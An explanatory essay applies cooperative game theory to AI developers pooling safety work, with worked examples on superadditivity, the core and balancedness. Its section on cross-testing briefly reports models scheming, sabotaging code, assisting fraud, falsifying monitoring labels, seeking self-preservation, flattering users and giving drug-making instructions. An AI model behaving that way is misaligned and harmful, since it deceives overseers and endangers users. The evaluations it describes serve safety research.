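# Superadditivity, balancedness and the pooling of safety resources by AI developers

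## Pooling safety work as a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can gain by acting together under binding agreements, and how they can divide the gain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it in 1944, and economists have since applied it to problems such as shared infrastructure and climate treaties. It can also be applied to AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time). Each developer runs its own safety research and testing, and some of that work overlaps, so they could do part of it together. The theory gives conditions under which all of them would gain from this, and under which no subgroup would then prefer to leave.

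### What developers can pool

Safety work draws on money, computing power (compute), evaluators and incident data. Money pays for salaries and grants, and researchers need compute to run experiments on large models. Evaluators, who may work inside or outside a company, test models for dangerous abilities and need access to them, sometimes before release. Incident data are records of failures and near misses, which help everyone decide where to look next. These resources differ in how developers can share them. An hour of compute used on one company's model is unavailable for another's, but many developers can use the same incident report.

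Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists seven forms that direct collaboration could take.

| Form | What the developers do | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety testing | Write and run common evaluations, and attack one another's models to find weaknesses | Tests catch failures that a single developer would overlook |
| Incident sharing | Tell one another about incidents and near misses | Fewer repeated mistakes |
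| Information sharing | Exchange evaluation metrics and alignment methods (ways of making a model pursue the goals its makers intend) | Less duplicated work, and good techniques spread sooner |
| Compute pooling | Open their infrastructure to one another for safety work | Faster and more intensive tests, and help for smaller developers |
| Joint model development | Build models together for use in safety evaluation | Common tools and easier comparison |
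| Joint pauses | Agree to stop development when a model crosses a danger threshold | Time to investigate and repair |
| Standard-setting | Write and adopt open technical standards | A higher baseline, and results that outsiders can compare |

Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) gives the same list, except for joint model development. Developers already do some of these things through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. A joint pause differs from the other items because each developer contributes by giving up progress. This is a far greater sacrifice than sharing an incident report, and it gives a rival far more reason to cheat.

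### Developers as players

*Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (2023) gives the standard definition of a cooperative game as a pair (N, v), where N is the set of players, here the developers. Any subset S of N is a coalition, including a single developer, and N itself is the grand coalition. The characteristic function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), the total value its members can secure by working together. The empty coalition is worth zero.

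Take two developers, A and B, who both want a suite of tests that reveals whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A suite costs 10 to build (all figures in this example are in millions of dollars). In failures caught before release it is worth 14 to A, which has more products in use, and 12 to B. Working alone, A nets 4 and B nets 2. If they build one suite together they spend 10 on it and another 2 on fitting it to both companies' models, so their joint net value is 14 + 12 − 12 = 14. The characteristic function is then:

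- v({A}) = 4
- v({B}) = 2
- v({A, B}) = 14

Joint work yields 8 more than separate work. That is the 10 they save on a second suite, less the 2 for fitting.

An allocation is a list of payoffs, one per developer. If A and B divide all that they earn together, their payoffs sum to 14. A will refuse less than 4 and B less than 2, so both will stay if A gets between 4 and 12 and B gets the rest. The core is the set of allocations that divide up all of v(N) and give every coalition at least its own worth. Two developers can only leave individually, but with three, any pair can also leave together. The number of coalition values to know rises from three with two developers to seven with three and 63 with six.

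The example also depends on payments between the two. Suppose A's engineers do all the building and A bears the full cost of 12. A then nets only 2, less than it could get alone, while B nets 12. A side payment from B to A of between 2 and 10 would leave each with at least what it could get alone. Transferable utility is the assumption that such payments are always possible and can be made without loss, so that a coalition can divide its total in any way. Without this assumption, a single number could not describe what a coalition can do for its members.

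### Binding contracts and the prisoner's dilemma

A non-cooperative game models which of the available actions each player will choose when nobody can enforce a promise. In the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, warns that AI development may become such a game, in which each developer does best individually by accelerating recklessly.

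A and B can fall into one too. Suppose each promises 6 towards the joint suite, but no court or auditor can hold them to it. If only one pays, the half-funded project still produces a cruder suite that both may use, worth 9 to A and 7 to B. If neither pays, each builds its own.

| | B pays | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 8, B 6 | A 3, B 7 |
| A withholds | A 9, B 1 | A 4, B 2 |

A and B each gain 1 by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and get a total of 6 instead of 14.

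Cooperative game theory skips this step by assuming that A and B can sign a binding contract. It studies which coalitions would then stay together and on what terms. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, the description of the game no longer includes actions. It gives only the value that each coalition can guarantee itself by binding agreement. The solutions are normative, since they concern how players ought to divide a surplus.

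However, self-interested developers may restrain themselves even without a contract. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Once either firm's capability passes the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (roughly, a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by departing from). At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Whether developers face anything like a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on the size of the shared risk. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the label outright.

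OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, calls safety a collective action problem and lists five things that make it easier to solve: trust that others will reciprocate, a larger shared benefit from safe development, less harm to a company whose rivals defect, less advantage to the defector, and a larger shared loss if things go wrong. All but the first change the entries in a table like the one above. A binding contract goes further by removing the row and column for withholding.

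### What v(S) could measure

The simplest candidate is money saved on duplicated work, as in the example. Developers know their own budgets, so a group of them could in principle estimate the saving by comparing their total spending on similar tests with the likely cost of one shared set. This takes some judgement, because suites that two teams build separately may catch different failures, and the second would then not be entirely redundant. Felstead gives avoiding redundant work as a reason to share information but does not estimate how much it would save.

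The other candidate for v(S) is the expected loss that the coalition's safety work avoids. Let p₀ be the probability of a catastrophe without that work, p(S) the probability with it, and L(S) the total that the members stand to lose. Then, before costs, v(S) is roughly (p₀ − p(S)) × L(S). Suppose A and B would each lose $20 billion. If joint testing lowers the probability by one percentage point, it is worth $400 million to them, fifty times the $8 million they gain by sharing a suite. If it lowers the probability by a hundredth of a point, it is worth $4 million, half as much as the sharing. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate which reduction is more realistic.

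*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the danger at any moment as shrinking exponentially as safety knowledge accumulates. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Estimating the value of pooled research would require a number like this. Gan obtained it by fitting the model to a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a strict safety regime lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Those percentages are judgements, so the 36 percent figure rests on opinion too. Gan presents the percentages from the example as a scenario and also reports results for a starting probability of 25 percent.

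The value of pooling also depends on whose losses count. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so safety work may be worth far less to developers than to everyone else. Gan counts only the labs' own stakes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how firms that had to bear part of the cost of their peers' catastrophic failures might insure one another, as many of the largest US law firms do through mutuals, or jointly commit to developing and sharing alignment technology. Such a liability rule would add losses to L(S) that a developer can now ignore, which would raise the value of pooling to its members even if the technology stayed the same.

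### What researchers have estimated so far

As of December 2026, no published work appears to estimate a characteristic function for real AI developers. Applying the theory to them is therefore an inference from general results, and the numerical examples with developers A, B and so on use invented figures.

Gan's model comes closest to providing a characteristic function for AI labs. In the model, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute goes to research would lengthen this period to 69 months and lower the probability to 4.1 percent. In effect, this compares a fully divided industry with a grand coalition. But the labs coordinate on speed, with safety effort held fixed, so the figures measure the value of slowing down together and provide little information about shared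 research. A characteristic function for three labs would also need a figure for each pair of labs.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models deals between two labs and includes the cost of finding a partner. In this model, direct deals are unprofitable for the labs at the outset. Most other related work has different players or a different purpose. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the players are AI agents. In one worked example, a pair is worth 0.21 but the trio that contains it is worth only 0.07, because coordination overhead outgrows the added skill. Two further works use the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution across all the orders in which the players could join. *To Achieve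 Truly Generalist Models, We Need to Incentivize Collaboration* proposes Shapley-based rules for sharing revenue among holders of data, model weights and compute. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, uses it to separate what AI companies contribute to their models from what the public contributes, with the aim of informing tax policy.

Climate economics gives an idea of what a real estimate would involve. *The Incentives to Participate in and the Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, an OECD working paper, uses a model of the world economy and climate to calculate what groups of regions gain by cutting emissions together. In the model, a coalition of virtually all regions is profitable as a whole but unstable, because the surplus is too small to compensate every region at once for giving up the chance to free ride, which means benefiting from the others' cuts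 without making its own.

### The argument for a grand coalition

The case for expecting developers to pool their safety work, all of them together, has five premises.

1. Pooling raises total value: two separate coalitions are never worth more apart than merged. This is superadditivity.
2. A stable division of the total exists: the core is not empty. The condition on v that guarantees this is balancedness.
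3. Outsiders do not matter: what a coalition can secure depends only on who is in it.
4. Members can pay one another whatever the division requires.
5. Contracts bind.

Therefore the grand coalition should form, and it should last.

Premise 1 alone does not guarantee that the grand coalition is stable. *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009), a tutorial for engineers, derives the incentive to form a grand coalition from superadditivity alone, then uses the core to study its stability. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) points out that a superadditive game can have an empty core, in which case the grand coalition may fall apart even though it produces the most value. An outside party, such as a government, might then have to subsidise the members to keep them together.

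Premise 3 is built into the characteristic function. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) distinguishes characteristic function games from partition function games, which allow coalitions to affect one another. Safety work seems hard to model as a characteristic function game, because a coalition could help or harm outsiders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) treats safety as something everyone can use without using it up, so outsiders would gain from a coalition's efforts. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, by contrast, a deal between two labs also speeds them up, and it raises the expected damage to everyone unless a fee makes the labs account for that damage.

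The fourth premise can fail in ordinary ways. *The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers* (2012) mentions players who value an extra dollar differently depending on what else they own, and settings that forbid side payments. The fifth depends on what developers can verify about one another and on which agreements antitrust law allows.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) studies players who keep signing and cancelling binding agreements, with unlimited side payments and a gain from every move to full cooperation. In this model, a grand coalition never dissolves once it forms, but it is less certain to form. Heitzig proves that it forms with three players, with any number of players who care little about the future, and when the dispute over shares is small relative to the gain from cooperating. It is not known whether four or more patient players with a larger dispute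 could keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

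## Superadditivity: is joint safety work worth more than separate work?

The case for a grand coalition starts from the premise that pooling never lowers total value. A game (N, v) is superadditive if every two coalitions S and T with no member in common satisfy

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T),

where S ∪ T is the coalition of all the members of both. The condition covers two single developers who join forces, a pair that takes in a third developer, and two blocs that merge. A merger that gains nothing still satisfies it; only a merger that destroys value violates it.

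If the game is superadditive, the grand coalition of all developers is worth at least as much as the total worth of the separate coalitions S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ in any split.

1. Merging the first two gives v(S₁ ∪ S₂) ≥ v(S₁) + v(S₂), so the total does not fall.
2. Adding S₃, then S₄ and so on does not lower it either, and the last merger produces N, so v(N) ≥ v(S₁) + … + v(Sₖ).

The proof covers only the total, not how it is divided, so the grand coalition may still be unstable. Strass (2026) illustrates this in *Cooperative Games*, a lecture at TU Dresden, with three hospitals that need X-ray machines. The numbers apply easily to AI developers.

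### Three developers and one facility

Suppose developers A, B and C each need a secure facility to test models for dangerous abilities. A small facility costs $5 million and can serve one or two developers. A large one costs $9 million and can serve all three. Let v(S) be what the members of a group S save together, in millions of dollars, compared with each buying its own small facility.

| Coalition | Cost if each member buys its own | Cost of a shared facility | Saving, v(S) |
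|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Any pair | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All three | 15 | 9 | 6 |

With three developers, there are only two kinds of merger to check. When two single developers join, their total value rises from 0 + 0 to 5, and when a pair takes in the third, the total rises from 5 + 0 to 6. Neither merger reduces the total value, so the game is superadditive.

If the three developers share the saving equally, each gets $2 million. But A and B would save $5 million, or $2.5 million each, if they left and shared a small facility. C would then have to buy a facility alone and would save nothing. Total spending would rise from $9 million to $10 million, with A and B together gaining $1 million and C losing $2 million.

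The new pair is not stable either. C can offer A 3 of the 5 that A and C would save together, which beats A's 2.5 and still leaves C with 2. B could then make a similar offer to C. The second developer to join adds 5 and the third adds only 1, so the third has little to offer a pair that already has most of the saving. Whether some unequal division of the 6 would keep all three together depends on a further condition, balancedness.

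### Why superadditivity can seem automatic

The game would still be superadditive if the large facility cost $12 million instead of $9 million. Sharing it would save the three developers only $3 million, less than the $5 million that a pair saves. But they could instead buy two small facilities for $10 million in total, put A and B in one and C in the other, and save $5 million.

The same reasoning applies to any merger:

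1. Apart, S can secure v(S) and T can secure v(T).
2. After merging, the members of S and the members of T can carry on exactly as they would have done apart.
3. The value v(S ∪ T) is what the merged coalition gets from its best option, so it cannot be less than v(S) + v(T).

Strass gives this as the intuition behind the definition. If it is right, superadditivity is hardly an assumption about AI developers, and we could accept it without examining any safety projects. It would also be a weak result, because it would hold even if the developers had nothing to gain from one another.

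The second step is the doubtful one. It requires that merging costs nothing in itself and takes no options away. (The first step has a gap too, if what S can secure depends on whether T has merged with others, as it does when there are spillovers.)

Some costs of joint work don't weaken the argument. In Strass's own counterexample, one group of programmers finishes part of a task in eight hours using the text editor Emacs, while another group finishes the rest using a different editor, vi. If the groups worked together, they might not finish in eight hours. But a sensible manager would keep them in separate rooms, and the merger would then do no harm. Slow decisions are often this kind of cost. If a joint committee takes months to approve a test, its members can go back to approving their own, unless a contract binds them to the committee.

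Other harms remain after the members go back to working separately. If merging exposes a developer's secrets to a rival, the rival keeps that knowledge. The merged coalition can then no longer operate as though it had never merged, so superadditivity can fail.

### What merging could cost

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) points out that a developer who lets a rival test its model thoroughly reveals the model's capabilities, safeguards and weak points to the company best placed to exploit them. The rival could also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers (distillation).

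Developers do take distillation seriously. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect it. Their cooperation is also an example of synergy, because each company sees only the queries sent to its own models, and a copying campaign that looks like ordinary traffic to one may be easier to recognise from the records of all three.

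A leak does not necessarily lower the value of a coalition, because v is the total for all its members. If B learns a technique from A, and A loses $3 million in sales while B gains $3 million, their total is unchanged, although A will want compensation. The total falls if they then compete harder on price, because the money they give up goes to their customers.

In the facility example, a net loss far too small to keep two developers apart can still mean that adding a third lowers the total saving. Suppose that every two developers who share a facility lose d million between them through leaks. A pair is then worth 5 − d. Three developers in one facility form three pairs, so together they are worth 6 − 3d. This is less than a pair and a lone developer are worth apart if d exceeds 0.5. At d = 1, for example, a pair saves 4 million and all three save only 3 million. The three could still avoid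 the extra loss by housing C separately, but not if every member of the coalition can read every test result.

Testing each other's models also exposes developers to liability that they cannot undo. Ehsan argues that if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a flaw, there is a record that the company knew of the risk. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, said in substance that the liability in such a case would be enormous. This makes mutual testing less valuable to developers but may make it more valuable to the public, since the threat of a lawsuit is a reason to fix the flaw.

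Safety methods may also make models more capable. For example, OpenAI (2025) describes reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, as useful for both capabilities and safety. A coalition that shared such a method could make its members' models safer but also speed up their progress. If the method cut the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points and the faster progress raised it by three, sharing would leave the members worse off by this measure. Nobody has measured either effect, but the risk seems greater for training methods than for tests, which mostly reveal a model's faults and not how to build a better one.

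### Sharing one test or running two

Two of the gains that Felstead lists, fewer blind spots and less duplicated work, can conflict when developers share a single set of tests.

Suppose A's and B's models share a dangerous flaw, and each developer's test suite has a 60 percent chance of catching it. If the suites' results are independent, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

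| Arrangement | Suites to build | Chance of catching the flaw in A's model | Chance that nobody catches it in either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tests its own model with its own suite | 2 | 60% | 16% |
| Both use one common suite | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Both suites test both models | 2 | 84% | 16% |

The common suite saves the cost of a second one and leaves each developer as likely as before to catch the flaw in its own model. But the chance that the whole industry misses the flaw rises from 16 to 40 percent. That matters if one developer's discovery would have warned the other, or if two simultaneous failures would do more than twice the damage of one. Cross-testing still requires both suites, and each developer has to run more tests, but it raises the chance of catching the flaw in each model to 84 percent.

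The figures depend on the suites being independent. If both teams have read the same papers and worry about the same dangers, their suites will tend to miss the same flaws and cross-testing will add less. Similarly, European Union rules on research agreements, which Felstead quotes, state that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities".

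Musk's case for cross-testing rests on this kind of difference. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a Chinese account of Musk's appearance at the All-In Summit on 15 September 2026, Musk proposed that the main developers give rivals access to new models before release through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send queries to a model. Each rival would run its own safety tests. Musk compared a developer to a writer who can no longer see the mistakes in a manuscript, and warned that a model tuned to particular tests may learn only to pass them. If so, a developer's own suite would catch fewer than 60 percent of the flaws in its own model, and a rival's suite would be worth more. Musk also argued that audits of the query logs would reveal any attempt at distillation. Audits might catch a tester who sent millions of queries, but logs cannot show what the tester's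 staff learned from reading the answers.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic tried cross-testing in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

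OpenAI tested whether a model obeys the business that deploys it when a user tries to override the business's instructions. Its tests also covered jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and scheming (here, deceptive or otherwise underhand behaviour in pursuit of a goal).

| Area | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
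|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Best of all when user and business conflicted; perfect score on guarding a password | o3 slightly behind on conflicts; also perfect on the password |
| Jailbreaks | Less robust overall | o3 and o4-mini more robust |
| Hallucination | Refused to answer as many as 70% of questions | o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more |
| Scheming | Sonnet 4 among the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on | o3 among the lowest rates; o4-mini weaker |

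Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), sabotage, attempts at self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, even giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but often sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

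The results were less uniform than VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* suggested. It summed up both sets as showing that reasoning models resist jailbreaks while general chat models are easier to misuse. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, held up well against jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests, yet it was among the models more willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

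By OpenAI's account, much of what the exercise found confirmed what the company already knew. Its own tests had already shown that its reasoning models were the more robust ones, and the weaknesses that Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on. Outside confirmation still has some value, because it makes a result less likely to be an artefact of one team's methods. Anthropic's suite also covered subjects outside OpenAI's priorities, such as whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and spirituality and gratitude. The exercise also prompted OpenAI to re-examine its own tests, a benefit to the tester that the calculation with two suites leaves out.

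The exercise apparently took little staff time. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it thought common tools and standards would make them easier next time. It also said that independent evaluators, including the American and British governments' AI institutes, could be particularly useful here. If so, developers could get part of the gain without forming a coalition with rivals, and the coalition would be worth correspondingly less.

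The results are not a reliable ranking or measure of synergy. Each company knew its own models better than the other's, and OpenAI disclaims any exact comparison. It reused some prompts from human testers' attacks on its own models without adapting them to Claude, so they may miss other weaknesses in Claude. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not catch flaws before release. A test of superadditivity would need the number of serious flaws that only the other company's tests had found and the cost of finding them, but OpenAI published neither.

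The pilot seems to show that cross-testing can add something with few direct drawbacks, at least when it is confined to released models. It gives less evidence about indirect drawbacks. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine article, notes that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

### Testing since the pilot

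Anthropic has continued to test other developers' models. An October 2025 study listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* put more than 300,000 queries to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, each forcing a choice between values. The study found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the documents that set out how models should behave. That month Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents build test environments for other models, and in January 2026 it added 70 scenarios and results for newer models. In July 2026 it published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

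These projects, which the blog does not describe as joint, suggest that a developer can learn a lot about its rivals' released models, and publish what it learns, without a partnership. That value is already included in v({A}) and v({B}), so it cannot count as a gain from merging. A coalition adds what a developer cannot get as an outsider, such as relaxed safeguards, access before release, or a rival's help in interpreting a strange result. Developers also have the most reason to withhold these from competitors.

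OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second agreement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported it in September, and 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item, relayed the terms. The contract would have been legally binding. It would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data. These terms would have limited leaks but also ruled out the pre-release checks that Musk proposed.

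According to Ehsan, the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan suspects that lawyers weighed an immediate commercial risk against a diffuse safety benefit, and concludes that cross-testing will almost certainly have to be compulsory. That is a plausible guess, but the deal could also have been worth more than separate testing and failed because the companies could not agree on how to share the gain or did not trust each other to keep to the terms.

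## Balancedness: when a stable division exists

Superadditivity is enough for a stable deal between two developers, but it may not be enough among three or more, because pairs and larger groups can leave as well as individuals. A division that satisfies all of them at once exists exactly when the game is balanced.

### The core of the facility game

For an allocation x, let xᵢ be developer i's payoff and x(S) the sum of the payoffs to the members of S. In these symbols the core, which the mathematician Donald Gillies introduced in the 1950s, is the set of allocations that satisfy

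x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

In the facility example, where any pair saves $5 million and all three save $6 million, the conditions are (in millions):

- x_A ≥ 0, x_B ≥ 0 and x_C ≥ 0
- x_A + x_B ≥ 5, x_A + x_C ≥ 5 and x_B + x_C ≥ 5
- x_A + x_B + x_C = 6

Adding the three inequalities for pairs counts each developer's share twice, so 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 15. Satisfying every pair would therefore take at least 7.5, but the three developers have only 6 to divide. The core is empty, so no division, however unequal, would keep all three together.

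### Balanced collections

The addition works because each developer belongs to two of the three pairs. If we give each pair a weight of ½, the weights of the pairs that contain any given developer sum to 1. A collection of coalitions is balanced if we can give each coalition S in it a positive weight λ(S) so that, for each developer, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to sum to 1.

The weights are easiest to understand as shares of time. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, imagine that each coalition runs an activity. It earns v(S) if all the members take part fully, and λ(S)v(S) if each devotes only a fraction λ(S) of "himself" to it. A balanced collection is then a timetable that fills every developer's year exactly. (In *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015), the weights are instead the probabilities of coalitions.)

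| Balanced collection | Weights | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| AB, C | 1, 1 | A and B work together all year, and C works alone |
| AB, AC, BC | ½, ½, ½ | Each developer spends half the year with each of the other two |
| AB, AC, AD, BCD | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅔ | A spends a third of the year with each of B, C and D, who spend the other two-thirds together |

The first row is an ordinary split into separate groups, each with a weight of 1. The coalitions AB and AC alone do not form a balanced collection, because each coalition would need a weight of 1 to fill B's year and C's year, and A would then have to do two years of work in one year.

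A game is balanced if

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every balanced collection, where the sum runs over its coalitions. In other words, no timetable of part-time coalitions earns more than all the developers working together full time. Superadditivity guarantees this for ordinary splits but not for part-time ones. In the facility game, the timetable with three half-time pairs earns ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, which is more than 6, so the game is superadditive but not balanced. The reverse can happen too. Balancedness compares everything with v(N), so two developers could lose by merging with each other and still gain by joining all the rest.

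The timetable does not have to be feasible. If A, B and C could hire a small facility for half of their tests at half the price, they could run three half-time pairs for $7.5 million in total. They would save $7.5 million, and the core would not be empty. The core is empty in the example because they have to buy facilities whole.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core of a game is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. Mizutani, Lee and Nishino (1994) date Olga Bondareva's linear programming proof to 1962. Lloyd Shapley's version followed in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

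A linear program finds the smallest (or largest) value of a sum subject to linear constraints. The proof starts from the smallest total payout that would satisfy every coalition, whether or not all the developers together can produce that much.

1. Minimise x(N) subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. Call the minimum P. Since N is itself one of the coalitions, P is at least v(N).
2. If P = v(N), the cheapest satisfactory payout is one the developers can afford, and it is in the core. If P is greater than v(N), they cannot afford any satisfactory payout, and the core is empty. So the core is non-empty exactly when P = v(N).
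3. Take any balanced collection, multiply each coalition's inequality by its weight, and add the results. On the left, each developer's payoff appears with a total weight of 1, so the left side is x(N). The right side is Σ λ(S)v(S). Every satisfactory payout is therefore at least Σ λ(S)v(S), and so is P.
4. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best lower bound that we can get by weighting and adding the constraints equals the minimum itself. To give a bound on x(N), the weights must leave each xᵢ with a coefficient of exactly 1, which makes the collection balanced. So P is the largest value of Σ λ(S)v(S) over all balanced collections.
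5. P therefore equals v(N) exactly when no balanced collection gives more than v(N), that is, when the game is balanced.

Step 3 uses only addition and is enough to prove that a core is empty. Step 4 gives the converse. If no timetable is worth more than v(N), a stable division must exist, even if nobody has found one. In the facility game, paying each developer 2.5 would satisfy every coalition, at a total of 7.5. The half-weights on the pairs prove that no smaller total would, so P = 7.5.

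### How cheap the large facility must be

If the large facility costs F million, the three developers save 15 − F million by sharing it. The core is non-empty when 15 − F ≥ 7.5, which means F ≤ 7.5. If F is 7.5, the only stable division gives each developer 2.5 million. If F is 7, the three save 8 million, and each can get anything from 2 to 3 million in a stable division.

The threshold can be understood as a cost per developer. Two developers sharing a small facility pay 2.5 each. The large facility must cost no more than that per developer, but at the original price of 9 it costs 3 each.

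A similar comparison works whenever the developers are interchangeable, so that a coalition's value depends only on its size. Let v(k) be the value of any k developers. With n developers in all, the core is non-empty exactly when

v(n)/n ≥ v(k)/k for every k smaller than n.

When developers are interchangeable, a stable division exists exactly when no smaller group can earn more per member than the whole group. If a division is in the core, so is every division made by swapping the developers' shares, and so is the average of all these divisions, which is the equal split. The equal split is therefore stable if any division is. It gives k developers k × v(n)/n, so it is stable when no group of k developers can earn more than that on its own.

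Suppose now that nobody sells a large facility, so developers can only pair up in small ones.

| Developers | Total saving | Saving per developer | Best a pair can do, per developer | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Non-empty |
| 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 2.5 | Empty |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Non-empty |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | Empty |
| 6 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Non-empty |

With an odd number of developers, one is always left without a partner and will undercut the members of an existing pair. A fifth developer could therefore destabilise an arrangement among four without reducing its value.

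### A leader and three rivals

Real developers are not interchangeable, which can make it harder to see which timetables matter. Suppose A has the most capable model and B, C and D are its rivals. A and any one rival are worth 6 together, the three rivals together are worth 6, and all four are worth 9. A developer alone is worth nothing.

The last timetable in the table of balanced collections gives

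⅓ × 6 + ⅓ × 6 + ⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 6 = 10,

which is more than 9, so the core is empty. The payoffs show the same thing. The rivals need 6 between them, or 2 each if they share equally, and A then needs 4 to be content with each of its possible partners. That makes 10. Paying each rival one more would allow A to accept one less, but the total would rise by 2.

The game can still be superadditive if, for example, two rivals are worth 2 on their own and any three developers are worth 6. No merger then lowers the total, but no agreement among all four can match the combined worth of the leader's separate offers and the rivals' option of working without the leader.

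### How many conditions there are

It is enough to check minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. Every other balanced collection is a weighted average of minimal ones, so its total value cannot exceed the highest total among them. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023) generated all the minimal balanced collections for up to seven players in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*.

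| Developers | Coalition values to know | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 132,422,036 |

Apart from the trivial condition v(N) ≤ v(N), none of these conditions is redundant for games in general, but superadditivity makes many of them redundant. Shapley and Shubik note that for a superadditive game, it is enough to check the minimal collections in which every two coalitions share a member. With three developers, this leaves one non-trivial test, v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2v(N), and with four it leaves 11.

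The computation is manageable for an industry with a handful of frontier developers. The list for seven players took 63 hours to generate, but it depends only on the number of players, so it can be reused for any game of that size. With the stored list for six players, Laplace Mermoud and colleagues checked 5,000 random games in about a second, compared with 25 seconds when they solved the linear program directly. Estimating the 63 coalition values for six developers would be harder, since most of those coalitions have never existed. Near the threshold, a small error in a few of these values could change the answer.

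### An exit fee: the least core

If the core is empty, charging any coalition S a fee ε for leaving might still keep the developers together. S has no reason to leave if x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε. The least core is the set of allocations that satisfy this inequality for every coalition except N, with ε set to the smallest value for which such an allocation exists.

In the facility game, adding the conditions for the three pairs now gives 2 × 6 ≥ 15 − 3ε, so the fee ε must be at least $1 million. A fee of $1 million is enough if the three developers share their saving equally, at $2 million each. Two developers who left would save $5 million and pay the $1 million fee, leaving them with the same $4 million they get by staying.

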